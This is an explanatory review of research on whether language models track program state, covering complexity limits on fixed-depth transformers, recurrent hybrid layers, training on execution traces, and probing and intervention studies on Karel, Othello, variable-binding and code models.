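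Every probe is also limited to finding what its trainer decided to look for. Some tools now translate hidden states into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one of them. Its training does not explicitly reward faithful explanations, and its makers checked their findings with independent methods. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes for Anthropic's interpretability team that it has become more urgent to improve and evaluate methods that inspect hidden states directly, because models may do more of their thinking without putting it into words.

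## What a model can compute in one pass, and what writing out the steps adds

Probes, patching and probability comparisons all examine what a model works out in one forward pass, in which the text goes through the model's layers once. The number of layers is fixed, so a 32-layer model applies the same 32 layers to a three-line program and to one whose loop runs a million times. If each turn of the loop depends on the one before, it is not obvious how a single pass could work out the result of the whole run.

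### Tracking five cups

State tracking is the task of working out which state a system ends up in, given its starting state and a sequence of updates. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, use the shell game as an example of the hardest kind. Someone shuffles five cups by swapping two at a time, and the player has to say what is now under each cup. The game is easy to write in Python, where `a, c = c, a` exchanges the values of a and c:

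| Line just run | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `a, b, c, d, e = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4` | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| `a, c = c, a` | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| `c, e = e, c` | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| `a, b = b, a` | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

The final value of a is 1. The task is hard because the order of the swaps matters, even though it involves no arithmetic and five values have only 120 possible arrangements. The same three swaps in reverse order leave a with 4, so counting how often each variable was swapped does not give the answer.

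The obvious method is to update the state one swap at a time, so that the state after swap $t$ is $s_t = f(s_{t-1}, x_t)$, where $x_t$ is the swap. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) explain in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* why this suits transformers badly. Information only moves up through the layers, so a layer can read what lower layers computed for earlier tokens, but not what higher layers did. Each new state therefore has to be computed at least one layer above the previous one, and a 32-layer model can track at most 32 swaps this way.

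### The limit from complexity theory

A cleverer method might need fewer layers. Complexity theory provides a limit that applies to every method. It models computation as circuits, which are networks of simple gates that each turn some input bits into one output bit. A circuit's depth is the longest chain of gates from input to output. Two classes of problem matter here:

- TC0 contains the problems that circuits of some fixed depth can solve, however long the input gets. A gate may read any number of bits and can count them, for example by outputting 1 when more than half are 1.
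- NC1 contains the problems that circuits can solve if their depth may grow with the logarithm of the input's length, so that doubling the input adds only a constant number of levels. Each gate reads at most two bits.

In both TC0 and NC1, the number of gates may grow only polynomially with the length of the input. Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1, because a shallow tree of two-bit gates can do the counting that a TC0 gate does. Researchers conjecture that NC1 also contains problems outside TC0, but papers from 2026 still state this as an assumption.

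A transformer resembles a TC0 circuit because its depth is fixed and attention can average over any number of tokens. Earlier work showed that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0, provided the precision of its internal numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the text's length. The five-cup game is as hard as any problem in NC1. David Barrington proved in 1986 that a simple translation turns any NC1 problem into a sequence of rearrangements of five objects, so that tracking the objects solves the problem. A fixed-depth transformer that could track five cups over sequences of every length could therefore be used to solve all of NC1 within TC0, which is impossible if the two classes differ.

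The result depends on the number of cups. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) shows how to reduce the three-cup game to tracking whether the number of swaps so far is odd or even and keeping a count modulo 3, both of which TC0 circuits can do. Five is the smallest number of cups for which the game cannot be reduced to such counts.

### What the theorem leaves open

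The theorem applies to a single model handling sequences of every length. It doesn't rule out a model that tracks swaps perfectly up to some very large length. A model can combine two swaps without knowing what the cups hold. For example, `a, c = c, a` followed by `c, e = e, c` amounts to "a takes c's value, c takes e's, and e takes a's". The model can combine all neighbouring pairs at once in this way, then pairs of pairs, and so on, which takes 7 rounds for 128 swaps and 20 for a million. Even if every round needed two layers, 40 layers would be enough for a million swaps. The theorem therefore can't explain why a large model fails on ten swaps, so the explanation must lie in what the model learned.

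The shortcut works only when a series of updates can be combined into one compact update. For example, adding 3 to x and then 4 is the same as adding 7. But if a loop halves x when it is even and otherwise replaces it with 3x + 1, the combined effect of several iterations depends on whether x was even at each one, and the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of iterations. A fixed number of layers should limit a model most on programs like this.

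Many programs require much less computation than the five-cup game. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes four kinds of assignment by the algebra of their updates, and tests models on all four with a benchmark called StateBench. A model can handle the easier kinds largely by looking values up. If a program sets x to 4 and later to 2, the model only has to find the most recent assignment, and attention is good at finding earlier text. The table shows results for small transformers trained on sequences of 8 to 256 assignments, and for four commercial models (Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna) asked for the final state.

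| Kind of assignment | Example | Small trained transformers | Commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set once | `x = 4`, never changed | learn it, but fail on much longer sequences | strong |
| Overwritten with a new value | `x = 4`, later `x = 2` | learn it, but fail on much longer sequences | strong |
| Updated from its own value | `x = x + 5` | fail on longer sequences | fall to chance at 10,000 to 64,000 tokens |
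| Set from another variable | `x, y = y, x` | do not fully learn it even at training lengths | fall to chance at 10,000 to 64,000 tokens |

Two open models with 7 billion parameters did worse. When they had to pick the right final state from five options, they scored at chance on the last kind at every length from 8 assignments up. Models also did much better when a sequence was written in the format of a well-known long-context test than as a list of edits to spreadsheet cells, although the updates were identical. A model that had learned a general procedure for tracking state shouldn't be so sensitive to format.

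The same paper argues that the harder kinds are common in real code. For programs from CruxEval, a benchmark of short Python functions, it counted the steps at which changing a variable's value could change the final output. Many programs were sensitive at nearly every step, as the harder kinds of sequence are, but many others were sensitive at very few. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because the theory links the harder kinds to how sensitivity grows with length, and CruxEval programs are short.

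### How trained models track permutations

Li and colleagues looked inside models that had learned the cup game. They further trained Pythia-160M, a small open language model, on sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects to give the arrangement after each one. Before looking, they worked out what probes and activation patching should find for each of several methods the models might be using. For example, if the model updated the state one step at a time, the share of positions at which a probe could read the current arrangement should rise linearly from layer to layer. If it combined neighbouring steps in pairs, that share should roughly double with each layer.

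The models showed the doubling pattern, and the patching results were consistent with it. There was no sign of step-by-step simulation, or of a method that handles all lengths within the same few layers. Some models combined steps in pairs from the start. Others first computed whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which is an easy count, and used pairwise combination for the rest. The order of the training data alone could determine which method a model learned. Both kinds of model were accurate up to about the length of their training sequences and then failed abruptly, although those without the odd-even step generally stayed accurate on longer sequences.

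The researchers stress that these patterns are necessary for each method but don't prove that a model uses it. The models were also small and trained only for this task, so a large code model may well work differently. Still, the result makes the tests described earlier harder to interpret. In pairwise combination, the model computes the arrangement after swap 100 by joining two long blocks of swaps, without using the arrangement after swap 99. A probe could read the arrangement after swap 99 perfectly, yet patching it could leave the next answer unchanged. An experimenter who expects the model to work through the swaps one at a time, as an interpreter would, would wrongly conclude that it doesn't use its information about the program.

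### Layers that carry a state forward

Another way round the limit is to change the architecture. In a recurrent layer, a memory passes from each token to the next within the same layer, so the state doesn't have to climb. *Olmo Hybrid* describes a model with 7 billion parameters in which three of every four layers are of a recurrent type called Gated DeltaNet and the fourth is ordinary attention. The recurrent layer keeps a matrix $S$ of fixed size and updates it at each token:

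$$S_t = \alpha_t\, S_{t-1}\,(I - 2\beta_t k_t k_t^\top) + v_t k_t^\top$$

Here $k_t$ selects which part of the memory to change, $v_t$ is new content, and $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$ are numbers between 0 and 1. The layer computes all of them from the current token. The factor 2 matters more than it seems to. Suppose two columns of $S$ hold the values of a and b, and take $k = (1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, $v = 0$, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ close to 1. With and without the factor 2, the bracket then becomes

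$$I - 2kk^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad I - kk^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The left-hand matrix swaps the two columns. The right-hand matrix replaces both with their average, which erases the difference between them. Merrill and colleagues note that several other recent hybrids, including Qwen 3.5 and Kimi Linear, leave the factor out.

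In a test of the theory, small recurrent and hybrid models trained on swap programs stayed almost perfect as the number of swaps grew, while the transformer's accuracy dropped quickly. Without the factor 2, the recurrent model scored 22% at 128 swaps, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Purely recurrent models, unlike transformers, are weak at recalling entries from a long list, because their fixed-size memory cannot hold it. When asked for one entry in a list of 128 bits, the recurrent model was right 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Only the hybrid reliably handled programs that combine the two tasks by shuffling five variables and then using one of them as an index into a list.

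So far these advantages have not carried over to models trained on ordinary text. This hybrid was one of the two 7-billion-parameter models that stayed at chance on StateBench's swaps, although its architecture can in theory track them. On code benchmarks it averaged 32.9 after the second stage of its training, compared with 32.1 for the comparable transformer. It did learn general knowledge from far less text, but ordinary pretraining does not seem to have taught it to track swaps.

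### Writing the state down

A transformer can also get around its fixed depth without changing its layers, by writing out intermediate results. If it writes "a is 2, c is 0" after the first swap, those tokens become input to the next pass, which has all its layers available to continue from them. The number of dependent steps is then limited by how much the model may write. The written tokens help because of their content. Merrill and colleagues cite a proof that transformers stay within TC0 even with a large supply of blank tokens, which add room for computation but carry no results forward.

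*Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) reports the same contrast in training. The experiments used three state-tracking tasks with 60 states each, the hardest of them NC1-complete. Transformers that wrote out every intermediate state learned all three almost perfectly, on sequences whose length was up to 100 times the model's number of layers. Transformers that answered directly failed as sequences grew, and so did a version with blank "pause" tokens. One of the tasks the direct models failed to learn is in TC0, so the theorem did not rule out their solving it.

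Patching showed that in the models that wrote out their steps, each new state depended mainly on the feed-forward layers, which combined the last written state with the next update. The models had learned a single step and applied it repeatedly.

### Training on execution traces

The same idea works for real code, where an interpreter can supply the states. In *What I Cannot Execute, I Do Not Understand*, Armengol-Estapé, Carbonneaux and colleagues (2025) collected about 300,000 Python functions and ran each on several automatically generated inputs. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, on the recorded states. Its accuracy at predicting complete states rose from 10.6% to 96.3%, and a variant reached 98.8%.

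The first two measure a single step. Given the current state of a CruxEval program, the model had to predict the state after one more line, including which line comes next and the value of every variable. The 98.8% is for a finer unit, one instruction of the bytecode into which Python translates each line, and the untrained model's score on that task was 2.8%. None of the three figures is the share of programs whose output the model got right:

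| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | One step right | Program output right |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted, no trace training | 10.6% (line), 2.8% (instruction) | 37.8% |
| Trained to give the output directly | not applicable | 49.3% |
| Trained on traces, line by line | 96.3% | 73.3% |
| Trained on traces, instruction by instruction | 98.8% | 73.5% |

The best variant, which wrote out only the variables that changed, got 79.7% of outputs right. The two columns differ because errors accumulate over the steps. The programs that the line-by-line model got right took 8.3 lines on average, and $0.963^{8.3}$ is 0.73, almost exactly its score on outputs. The same calculation for the instruction-level model, with 38.8 instructions, gives 63%. Its actual score was higher, at 73.5%, so its errors probably cluster in certain programs.

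The untrained model shows the opposite mismatch, getting more than a third of outputs right but only a tenth of single steps. It may often reach an output without following the program's execution, or the unfamiliar format of the states may have confused it. The study doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

On long runs, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues got the best results by showing the model only the current state, which it replaced at each step, instead of the whole history. In one test, the model had to say how many turns a loop takes to reach 1 if it halves even numbers and replaces each odd number x with 3x + 1. The model trained to answer directly was right for the four smallest of nine starting numbers. The model that worked line by line was right for eight, including 3,038, which required 619 correct predictions in a row. A binary counter program required 14,055. With only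 nine inputs per program, these tests show that the method can work but don't reliably measure how often it does. Still, no single pass could simulate so many steps one after another.

Training on traces did little to improve the model's ability to write code. On HumanEval, a standard test of writing short functions, the model scored 56.7% after training on a general set of coding examples alone, and between 53.7% and 58.5% with traces added, depending on their format.

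Training on traces also doesn't guarantee reliable execution of longer programs. Sun (2025), in *An empirical study on the limitation of Transformers in program trace generation*, trained ten variants of a small transformer, with about 154 million parameters, on programs whose only arithmetic was adding or subtracting 1. The training traces had up to 103 steps. On traces of 172 to 300 steps, nine of the ten variants got fewer than 40% completely right, and the variant with the most common way of encoding token positions got 3.9% right. On programs longer than those in training, no variant got more than 65% right. All of these tests fitted within the text length the models had trained on.

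The measure is strict because one wrong step makes the whole trace wrong. If errors were independent, getting 3.9% of traces right over about 236 steps would correspond to about 98.6% accuracy per step. But one variant, in which some attention heads favour nearby tokens and others ignore position, got 93.5% of the long traces right. This suggests that the failures came more from trouble finding the right place in a long text than from misunderstanding what a line does.

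### Code World Model and its failures

The largest published attempt at trace training is *CWM* (Code World Model), which trained a model with 32 billion parameters. The training data included traces of more than 120 million Python functions, 70,000 runs of solutions to programming contests, and the unit tests of more than 21,000 repository builds. It also included 75 million traces that another model had rewritten in ordinary English, and 3 million records of coding agents at work. Most of this data was used midway through training, before the model was trained to follow instructions.

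Each step of a trace gives the local variables just before a line runs, followed by the line. Two dots stand for a value that has not changed since the previous step. In a simplified version of this format, the four-line program from earlier looks like this:

| Variables before the line | Line |
|---|---|
| none | `x = 3` |
| x: 3 | `y = x + 2` |
| x: .., y: 5 | `x = y * 2` |
| x: 10, y: .. | `print(x - y)` |

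To run the last line, the model has to look back one row for the value of y. The trace replaces state tracking with short calculations and lookups, and transformers are good at lookups. *CWM* reports 94.3% on predicting CruxEval outputs, and 65.8% on a benchmark of real bug fixes when the model could choose among several attempts.

Rahmani had the model write out traces to reach its answers, and it was correct on 85.0% of CruxEval programs and 91.4% of HumanEval programs. Some failures occurred because a loop adds a new state to the trace at every iteration, so a long loop can use up the token budget before the program ends. This caused nearly half of the HumanEval failures. On CruxEval, the model ran out of tokens on only 0.8% of programs and gave wrong answers on 14.2%.

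On CruxEval, strings made up 46% of the outputs but 73% of the wrong answers. To find out whether the errors came from the programs or the strings, Rahmani nested simple functions inside one another. With numbers, lists and other non-string data, the model was right on all 70 programs with five nested functions. With strings, accuracy fell from 75% for two nested functions to 25% for five, although the model got the individual functions right 95.3% of the time. If errors on the individual functions were independent, accuracy for five would be 79%.

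Rahmani attributes the errors to tokenisation. The separator `-.` is a single token on its own, but in `a-.-.b` the same characters fall into different tokens, so a model asked to split the string there may not find the separator. The examples fit this explanation well, but the experiment never tested it by changing the tokeniser. The errors could also arise because nested string functions produce strings that look less and less like anything in the training data.

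The last test was the cup game written as code, with each line reassigning all five variables at once. The model failed completely from 64 lines on. Usually it wrote a wrong next line, often one that appeared nowhere in the program, and every later state was then wrong. When given the correct line at each step, the model stayed about 90% accurate even after 128 lines. Rahmani concludes that the model can carry a state forward over long runs and that its real weakness is writing the correct next line.

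That conclusion is too generous. In a blog post about the work, Rahmani explains that the correct state was also restored after every line, so the model never had to track more than one step. The 90% measures performance on a single update late in a long text. The point a program has reached is also part of its state, so a model that continues with a line the program does not contain has lost track of the run, even if it can still carry out any line it is given.

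### What this means for testing

Scores with and without written steps measure different abilities. When a model writes out the steps, it needs to compute each one correctly, track where it is in the program, and finish within its token budget. Without written steps, it has to compute the whole run within its layers. In experiments by Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, a version of a model trained to write out the steps scored 79.7%, while a version of the same model trained to answer without them scored 49.3% on the same programs. A low score on a long program without written steps is weak evidence that a model doesn't know what the individual lines do.

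To measure what a model can compute in one pass, an experimenter has to make it answer immediately, or compare the probabilities of possible answers before it has written anything. Probes also have to be applied before the model writes out its steps, because once a trace containing "x: 10" is in the text, a probe that finds 10 in the hidden states may only be detecting the written value. Experiments on commercial models need particular care, because many of these models reason at length before they answer, and the user may see only the answer.

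A middle option is to ask the model for the program's state several lines ahead without writing out the steps in between. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues trained a version of Llama to do this for one to ten lines. Within one pass, the model was much better at predicting the next line, which it got right 95.1% of the time on average, than the variables, which it got right 66.8% of the time. Accuracy fell gradually with distance.

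## A small model trained only on programs and their results

Charles Jin and Martin Rinard of MIT trained a model only on text that they generated themselves. The first version of their study, *Evidence of Meaning in Language Models Trained on Programs* (2023), used shorter programs and a single control. They published the full study in 2024 at ICML, a machine-learning conference.

### A robot on a grid

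The programs use Karel, a teaching language from 1970s Stanford, in which a robot moves around an 8 by 8 grid. Some squares hold obstacles or markers. Jin and Rinard kept five operations and left out loops and conditions, so each program is a list of operations. The `move` operation takes the robot forward one square unless an obstacle is in the way, `turnRight` and `turnLeft` rotate it on the spot, and `putMarker` and `pickMarker` add or remove a marker on the robot's square.

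The training text contained 500,000 random programs of 6 to 10 operations. Jin and Rinard ran each program on five random grids, then wrote out the starting and finishing grids, with one token per square, followed by the program. The text never shows a grid partway through a run. They trained a 350-million-parameter transformer from scratch on this text, using only next-token prediction, which took about eight days on one graphics processor. The trained model received only starting and finishing grids and had to write the program. In 92.4% of new cases, its program turned all five starting grids into the right finishing grids.

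Tracking the robot's position would help the model predict the next operation. If the robot is facing its goal from one square away, the last operation is probably `move`. The programs are also short enough that the model's fixed number of layers should not prevent it from tracking the position.

### What the probes found

Jin and Rinard had the model write programs and saved its hidden state at each operation, averaged over all layers. They also ran each unfinished program in an interpreter to find out where the robot really was. Their probes predicted three facts from the hidden state: the direction the robot faces, its position, and whether there is an obstacle in front of it. They call the probe's average accuracy on these facts the semantic content of the hidden states. For the current state, meaning the one after the operation the model is just writing, the results in per cent were:

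| Probe | Semantic content |
|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 79.1 |
| Neural network, two hidden layers | 82.3 |

The model could have achieved this partly by recalling results from training. Every training program had at least six operations, however, so the grid after one to five operations never appeared as the result of a program that short. The test programs could be shorter. The table gives the accuracy of the strongest probe by the number of operations run so far:

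| Operations so far | Results of this length in training | Direction | Position | Obstacle ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | 89.1 | 93.3 | 79.5 |
| 3 | no | 86.8 | 80.3 | 78.5 |
| 5 | no | 87.1 | 74.9 | 80.4 |
| 6 | yes | 87.6 | 73.6 | 80.5 |
| 8 | yes | 75.0 | 62.9 | 80.2 |

Accuracy on position falls steadily as programs get longer, as expected if small errors accumulate during a run, and it does not rise at six operations. The linear probe's accuracy on direction does jump there, from 51.5% to 59.9%, which Jin and Rinard take as a sign of some recall as well. The obstacle scores are harder to judge because a robot on a random grid may usually face open ground, in which case a probe that always answered "no" might score well.

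MIT News' *LLMs develop their own understanding of reality as their language abilities improve* describes three phases of training. At first the model's output was repetitive and mostly unintelligible. Next it wrote well-formed programs that didn't do the task. In the last phase the programs began to work, and the probes became more accurate at the same time. In the 2023 version of the study, the probe's accuracy accounted for 97% of the variation in the model's success rate during training. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because almost any two things that improve during a single training run will correlate.

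The probes could also partly predict the robot's state after operations that the model had not yet written. Repeating the current state is a fair baseline, because three of the five operations leave the robot's direction unchanged. The 2023 version compared the probes with the best possible guess from the current direction alone, which was right 62.2% of the time one step ahead and 40.7% two steps ahead. When a probe had decoded the current direction correctly, the probes for future directions were right 68.4% and 61.0% of the time.

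Jin and Rinard compare this to the way a speaker has a message in mind before finding the words. Part of it has a simpler explanation. The model's input includes the finishing grids, and the programs it wrote in that version averaged only 1.6 operations, so the state two steps ahead must often have been the final one. The model could copy that state from the finishing grid without planning.

### The token-record hypothesis

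A probe could score highly even if the model has not worked out where the robot is. The hidden state might contain only the starting grids and a record of the operations so far, and the probe, trained with the correct states as labels, could have learned to run the operations itself. Jin compares the probe to a forensic analyst who is given a pile of data and an explanation of how the robot moves, and who might find the robot's movements in the data or find only the instructions and follow them.

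Control tasks with random labels can't separate these two cases. A probe that had learned to run programs would fail on random labels, and so would one that simply read off the robot's state. Jin and Rinard therefore devised a control that they call a semantic probing intervention, whose labels still come from running programs:

1. They kept the model's programs and the saved hidden states exactly as they were.
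2. They changed what the operations mean and ran the same programs again, which gave a different sequence of robot states.
3. They trained a new probe to predict these altered states from the old hidden states.
4. They compared its accuracy with that of the original probe.

If the hidden states hold only a record of tokens, the new probe should do about as well as the old one, because following instructions under one set of rules should be no harder than under another. But if the hidden states hold the robot's true state, the new probe has to convert that state into the altered one, so it should do worse.

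Jin and Rinard used two sets of altered rules. The "flip" rules swap `turnRight` and `turnLeft`. The "adversarial" rules reassign all five operations: `move` turns the robot left, `turnRight` moves it forward, `turnLeft` turns it right, `putMarker` turns it left and `pickMarker` turns it right. Here is a short program on open ground, with positions given as column and row, and rows counted northwards:

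| Operation | True rules | Flip rules | Adversarial rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | (3, 3) north | (3, 3) north | (3, 3) north |
| `move` | (3, 4) north | (3, 4) north | (3, 3) west |
| `turnRight` | (3, 4) east | (3, 4) west | (2, 3) west |
| `move` | (4, 4) east | (2, 4) west | (2, 3) south |
| `putMarker` | (4, 4) east | (2, 4) west | (2, 3) east |

The flip column mirrors the true one. It swaps east and west if the robot started facing north or south, and swaps north and south if the robot started facing east or west. A probe that reads the true direction needs only one more fact to get the flipped direction right: whether the robot started on the north-south or east-west axis. The adversarial column has no such simple relation to the true one.

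The probes did worse under both sets of altered rules. With the flip rules and the strongest probe, though, the difference was only 1.7 percentage points. Jin and Rinard also repeated the test with the finishing grids replaced by empty ones, making the model read randomly generated programs instead of writing its own. These are the scores in per cent for the state after the last operation the model had read:

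| Probe | True rules | Flip rules | Adversarial rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 60.5 | 59.8 | 51.5 |
| One hidden layer | 79.8 | 79.5 | 64.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.5 | 82.4 | 77.7 |

The flip rules now barely change the probes' scores, while the adversarial rules lower them by 5 to 15 points. Scores under the true rules are still high, although the model's training data contained no empty finishing grids.

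The two hypotheses also seem compatible, given the last number in the table. Under the adversarial rules, marker operations turn the robot, but under the true rules they change neither its direction nor its position. A probe that scores 77.7% on the altered states must therefore be using some record of the marker operations in the hidden state. The model seems to keep much of the list of tokens as well as some information about where the robot is.

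### How much the control excludes

Jin and Rinard argued that a drop under any set of altered rules is enough to reject the token-record hypothesis. That holds only if nothing else makes the altered states harder to predict. A year later, their *Latent Causal Probing* (2024) identified two ways their control had failed to meet this condition.

In the main experiment, the model's input included the finishing grids, which came from the true rules. Its hidden states could therefore contain information about the true outcome even if the model had computed nothing about the intermediate steps. That information would help the original probe but not the new one. This may well explain the small flip effect, since for the strongest probe the effect shrank from 1.7 points to about 0.1 when the finishing grids were empty.

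The adversarial rules also make the task harder. Two of the five operations change the robot's direction under the true rules, but under the adversarial rules four do, and none leaves the robot as it was. A probe that only followed a list of tokens would have more to keep track of and might make more mistakes.

*Latent Causal Probing* sets out what a fair control requires. Let $\text{acc}(A, B)$ be the accuracy of a probe for robot states under rules $B$, applied to a model trained on text from rules $A$. With $T$ for the true rules and $S$ for the altered ones, the control measures

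$$\text{acc}(T, T) - \text{acc}(T, S)$$

The more informative quantity is how much worse the original probe would do on a model that had learned from a world with different rules:

$$\text{acc}(T, T) - \text{acc}(S, T)$$

The second quantity isolates the model's contribution, because the probe has the same task in both terms and only the model's training differs. Measuring it directly requires training a second model. But the first quantity cannot exceed the second when $\text{acc}(T, S) \ge \text{acc}(S, T)$, so a positive drop is then evidence about the model. This condition holds if the altered rules only shuffle meanings among the operations. An untrained network has not learned a meaning for `turnRight`, so a world in which it means "turn left" is equally hard to learn. The adversarial rules do more than shuffle meanings, because they discard the two marker operations and use both turns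 twice.

The new experiment used rules that do pass it, under which `turnRight` turns left, `turnLeft` moves forward and `move` turns right. Jin and Rinard also replaced the finishing grids with copies of the starting ones and tested random programs of up to 15 operations. All three kinds of probe showed a drop. For program lengths that had occurred in training, it was about 12 points for the probe with one hidden layer and 15 for the one with two. For lengths that had not, it was about 4 and 7 points. These two probes' raw scores were higher at the new lengths (52% and 58%, compared with 48% and 51%), so a probe can score higher even when the model contributes less.

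When Jin and Rinard swapped only left and right, the drop was just noise around zero. They attribute this to the similarity of mirrored states and note that one failed control does not refute the hypothesis. This is fair, but it also means the flip result in the original paper deserves little weight. The evidence that the model itself represents the robot's state comes mainly from the corrected control.

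Jin's doctoral thesis, *On the Acquisition of Formal Semantics in Statistical Models of Language* (2024), combines the two studies and concludes that models trained only to predict text can recover the hidden variables behind it. The corrected control supports that conclusion for this small world. But the drops are modest, and they don't show how much of the probe's score comes from the model and how much from the probe's own calculations. Training a second model under altered rules would give a more direct answer, and would be practical at eight days on one processor. *MetaOthello* (2026) varies the rules of a board game in training, so that the same moves lead to different boards.

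### The missing test of use

None of these experiments shows that the model uses the robot's state to choose the next operation. Rinard told MIT News that the results are consistent with this, but that "our experiments are not designed to answer this next question". Answering it would require intervening on the model's representation of the robot's direction or position, but the control changes only the probe's labels. The saved hidden states are of little use for such an intervention because they are averages over all layers, and no part of the model takes that average as input.

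An earlier study of a board game included such a test. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million random games of Othello, in which players place discs and turn over their opponent's. Each game was a list of the squares played, so the training text never showed a board. The move the model rated most likely was illegal in 0.01% of positions. When the researchers left every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves out of the training data, the rate was still 0.02%, so the model can't simply have memorised games.

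A linear probe misclassified squares as black, white or empty at least 20.4% of the time, only slightly better than the 26.7% for an untrained network. A probe with a hidden layer had an error rate of only 1.7% at the best layer, compared with about 25% for an untrained network. The researchers then adjusted the model's hidden states, layer after layer, until the probe's output changed for one square, for example from white to black. They compared the model's new predictions with the legal moves on the changed board, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed. The new predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, whereas the original predictions would have averaged 2.68. On boards that no legal game can reach, the figures were 0.06 and 2.59. The model evidently uses its representation of the board to predict moves, even for positions that could not have appeared in its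 training data.

The linear probe had failed because of its labels. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that linear probes work if they classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. Since the players take turns, a disc that stays black switches between "mine" and "yours" at every move. Someone probing a code model could make the same mistake by looking for a variable's value when the model stores, for example, the difference between that variable and another.

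Training can affect how much a model relies on such a representation. *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (2025) changed the state of a Rubik's cube represented inside a model, and counted a success when the model's next move suited the new state. Models explicitly trained to represent the cube's state passed this test more often than a model without that training.

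### Following chains of variables

Karel programs have no variables. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, studied programs that consist of almost nothing else. Each has 16 assignments and a last line that asks for the value of one variable. Here is a shortened example:

```
b = 8
k = 3
q = b
m = k
z = q
#z:
```

The answer is 8, and finding it takes three steps: z to q, q to b, and b to 8. The other lines are distractors. The researchers generated 500,000 programs with chains of one to four steps, and trained a 12-layer transformer with 37.8 million parameters on 450,000 of them. In early experiments with fewer distractors or shorter chains, models relied on shortcuts and never learned to follow the assignments.

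Training again had three phases. For the first 800 steps, the model learned only that the answer is a digit, and was right about 12% of the time. Its accuracy then jumped to 56%, mostly because it had learned to answer with the number on the first or second line, where long chains tend to start. Accuracy then jumped again, to more than 99.9% on programs it had not been trained on. Five more training runs from different random starting points went through the same phases.

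To find out how the trained model does this, Wu and colleagues used activation patching. They replaced hidden states with those from a run in which the chain started with a different number, and looked for the places where this made the model output the new number. These places formed a path along the chain. The number moved from one assignment to the next in layers 6 to 9, and from the queried variable to the final token in the last layers.

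The researchers also identified 10 directions in the hidden states that carry numbers and 26 that carry variable names. Swapping only the number directions between two programs changed the answer as predicted in 92.17% of cases, and swapping only the name directions did so in 87.08%. These results meet the standard of use, which the Karel study did not test.

The trained model still uses the old shortcut when the answer is on the first line, sending that number straight to the final token in the first layer. It uses the general method only when the shortcut would be wrong. The model stayed accurate on chains of up to 13 steps, more than three times as long as any in training, provided the answer was not on the first two lines. When the answer was on the first line, accuracy fell sharply in programs much shorter or longer than the training length. Averaging over all programs would have hidden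 this difference between the two methods.

Probing the same model gave very different results. Wu and colleagues trained linear probes to read the values of all variables from the hidden state at the end of each line. At the best layer, the probes recovered 30.87% of assigned values and the complete program state only 8.90% of the time. Even the 8.90% figure may overstate the model's ability, because one line in 16 is the first line of a program, where only one variable has a value. The researchers conclude that the model follows the assignments it needs and does not keep a full list of values in any one place. From the probe results alone, someone could easily have decided that the model had not learned to track variables at all.

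A hidden state can also retain values that the program has already discarded. In *A Small-Scale System for Autoregressive Program Synthesis Enabling Controlled Experimentation*, Webb and Ramapuram (2026) trained a model with 280 million parameters on programs for a simple integer calculator. Some of these programs compute two numbers and compare them, which removes both from the calculator's memory. A probe could still read both numbers afterwards, almost as accurately as before. The model completed comparisons perfectly for numbers in its training range, but its accuracy on equality comparisons outside that range averaged 46%.

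## Types and null values inside models trained on ordinary code

The models in the last section were small and learned from artificial programs. It is harder to test whether models trained on ordinary code represent program states, because much of that code won't run without its libraries, settings and inputs. But some facts about a program's behaviour follow from its text. One is a variable's type, which is the kind of value it holds, such as an integer, a string of characters or a list. In the four-line program, x is first 3 and then 10, but a type checker can establish without running the program that x is always an integer. Such facts suit probing because a tool can label any number of programs with them, and the labels hold for every input.

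### Early probes of code models

Probing was almost unknown for code models when Karmakar and Robbes (2021), in *What do pre-trained code models know about code?*, trained linear probes on three of them. For comparison they added BERT, a model trained on English text. The probes had to predict four properties of Java code: its length, the kind of syntax element a token belongs to, the number of independent paths through a method, and whether the code contains an invalid type. These are the accuracies in per cent:

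| Property | Guessing | BERT | Three code models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length, in five bands | 20.00 | 76.05 | 68.15 to 71.10 |
| Syntax element, 20 kinds | 5.00 | 89.90 | 85.50 to 92.55 |
| Number of paths, 0 to 9 | 10.00 | 42.65 | 40.80 to 46.70 |
| Invalid type | 50.00 | 86.85 | 90.10 to 97.20 |

BERT did nearly as well as the code models and beat them all on the length task. Karmakar and Robbes suspected that the code models had encoded less about code than expected. It is at least as likely that the tasks required little knowledge of code. The invalid-type task was meant to test semantics, but the researchers made the invalid types by swapping neighbouring letters, which turns `int` into something like `itn`. A model can detect that change without encoding what an integer is. Karmakar and Robbes (2023) again found BERT competitive on some tasks in *INSPECT*, a follow-up with 15 tasks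 and eight code models.

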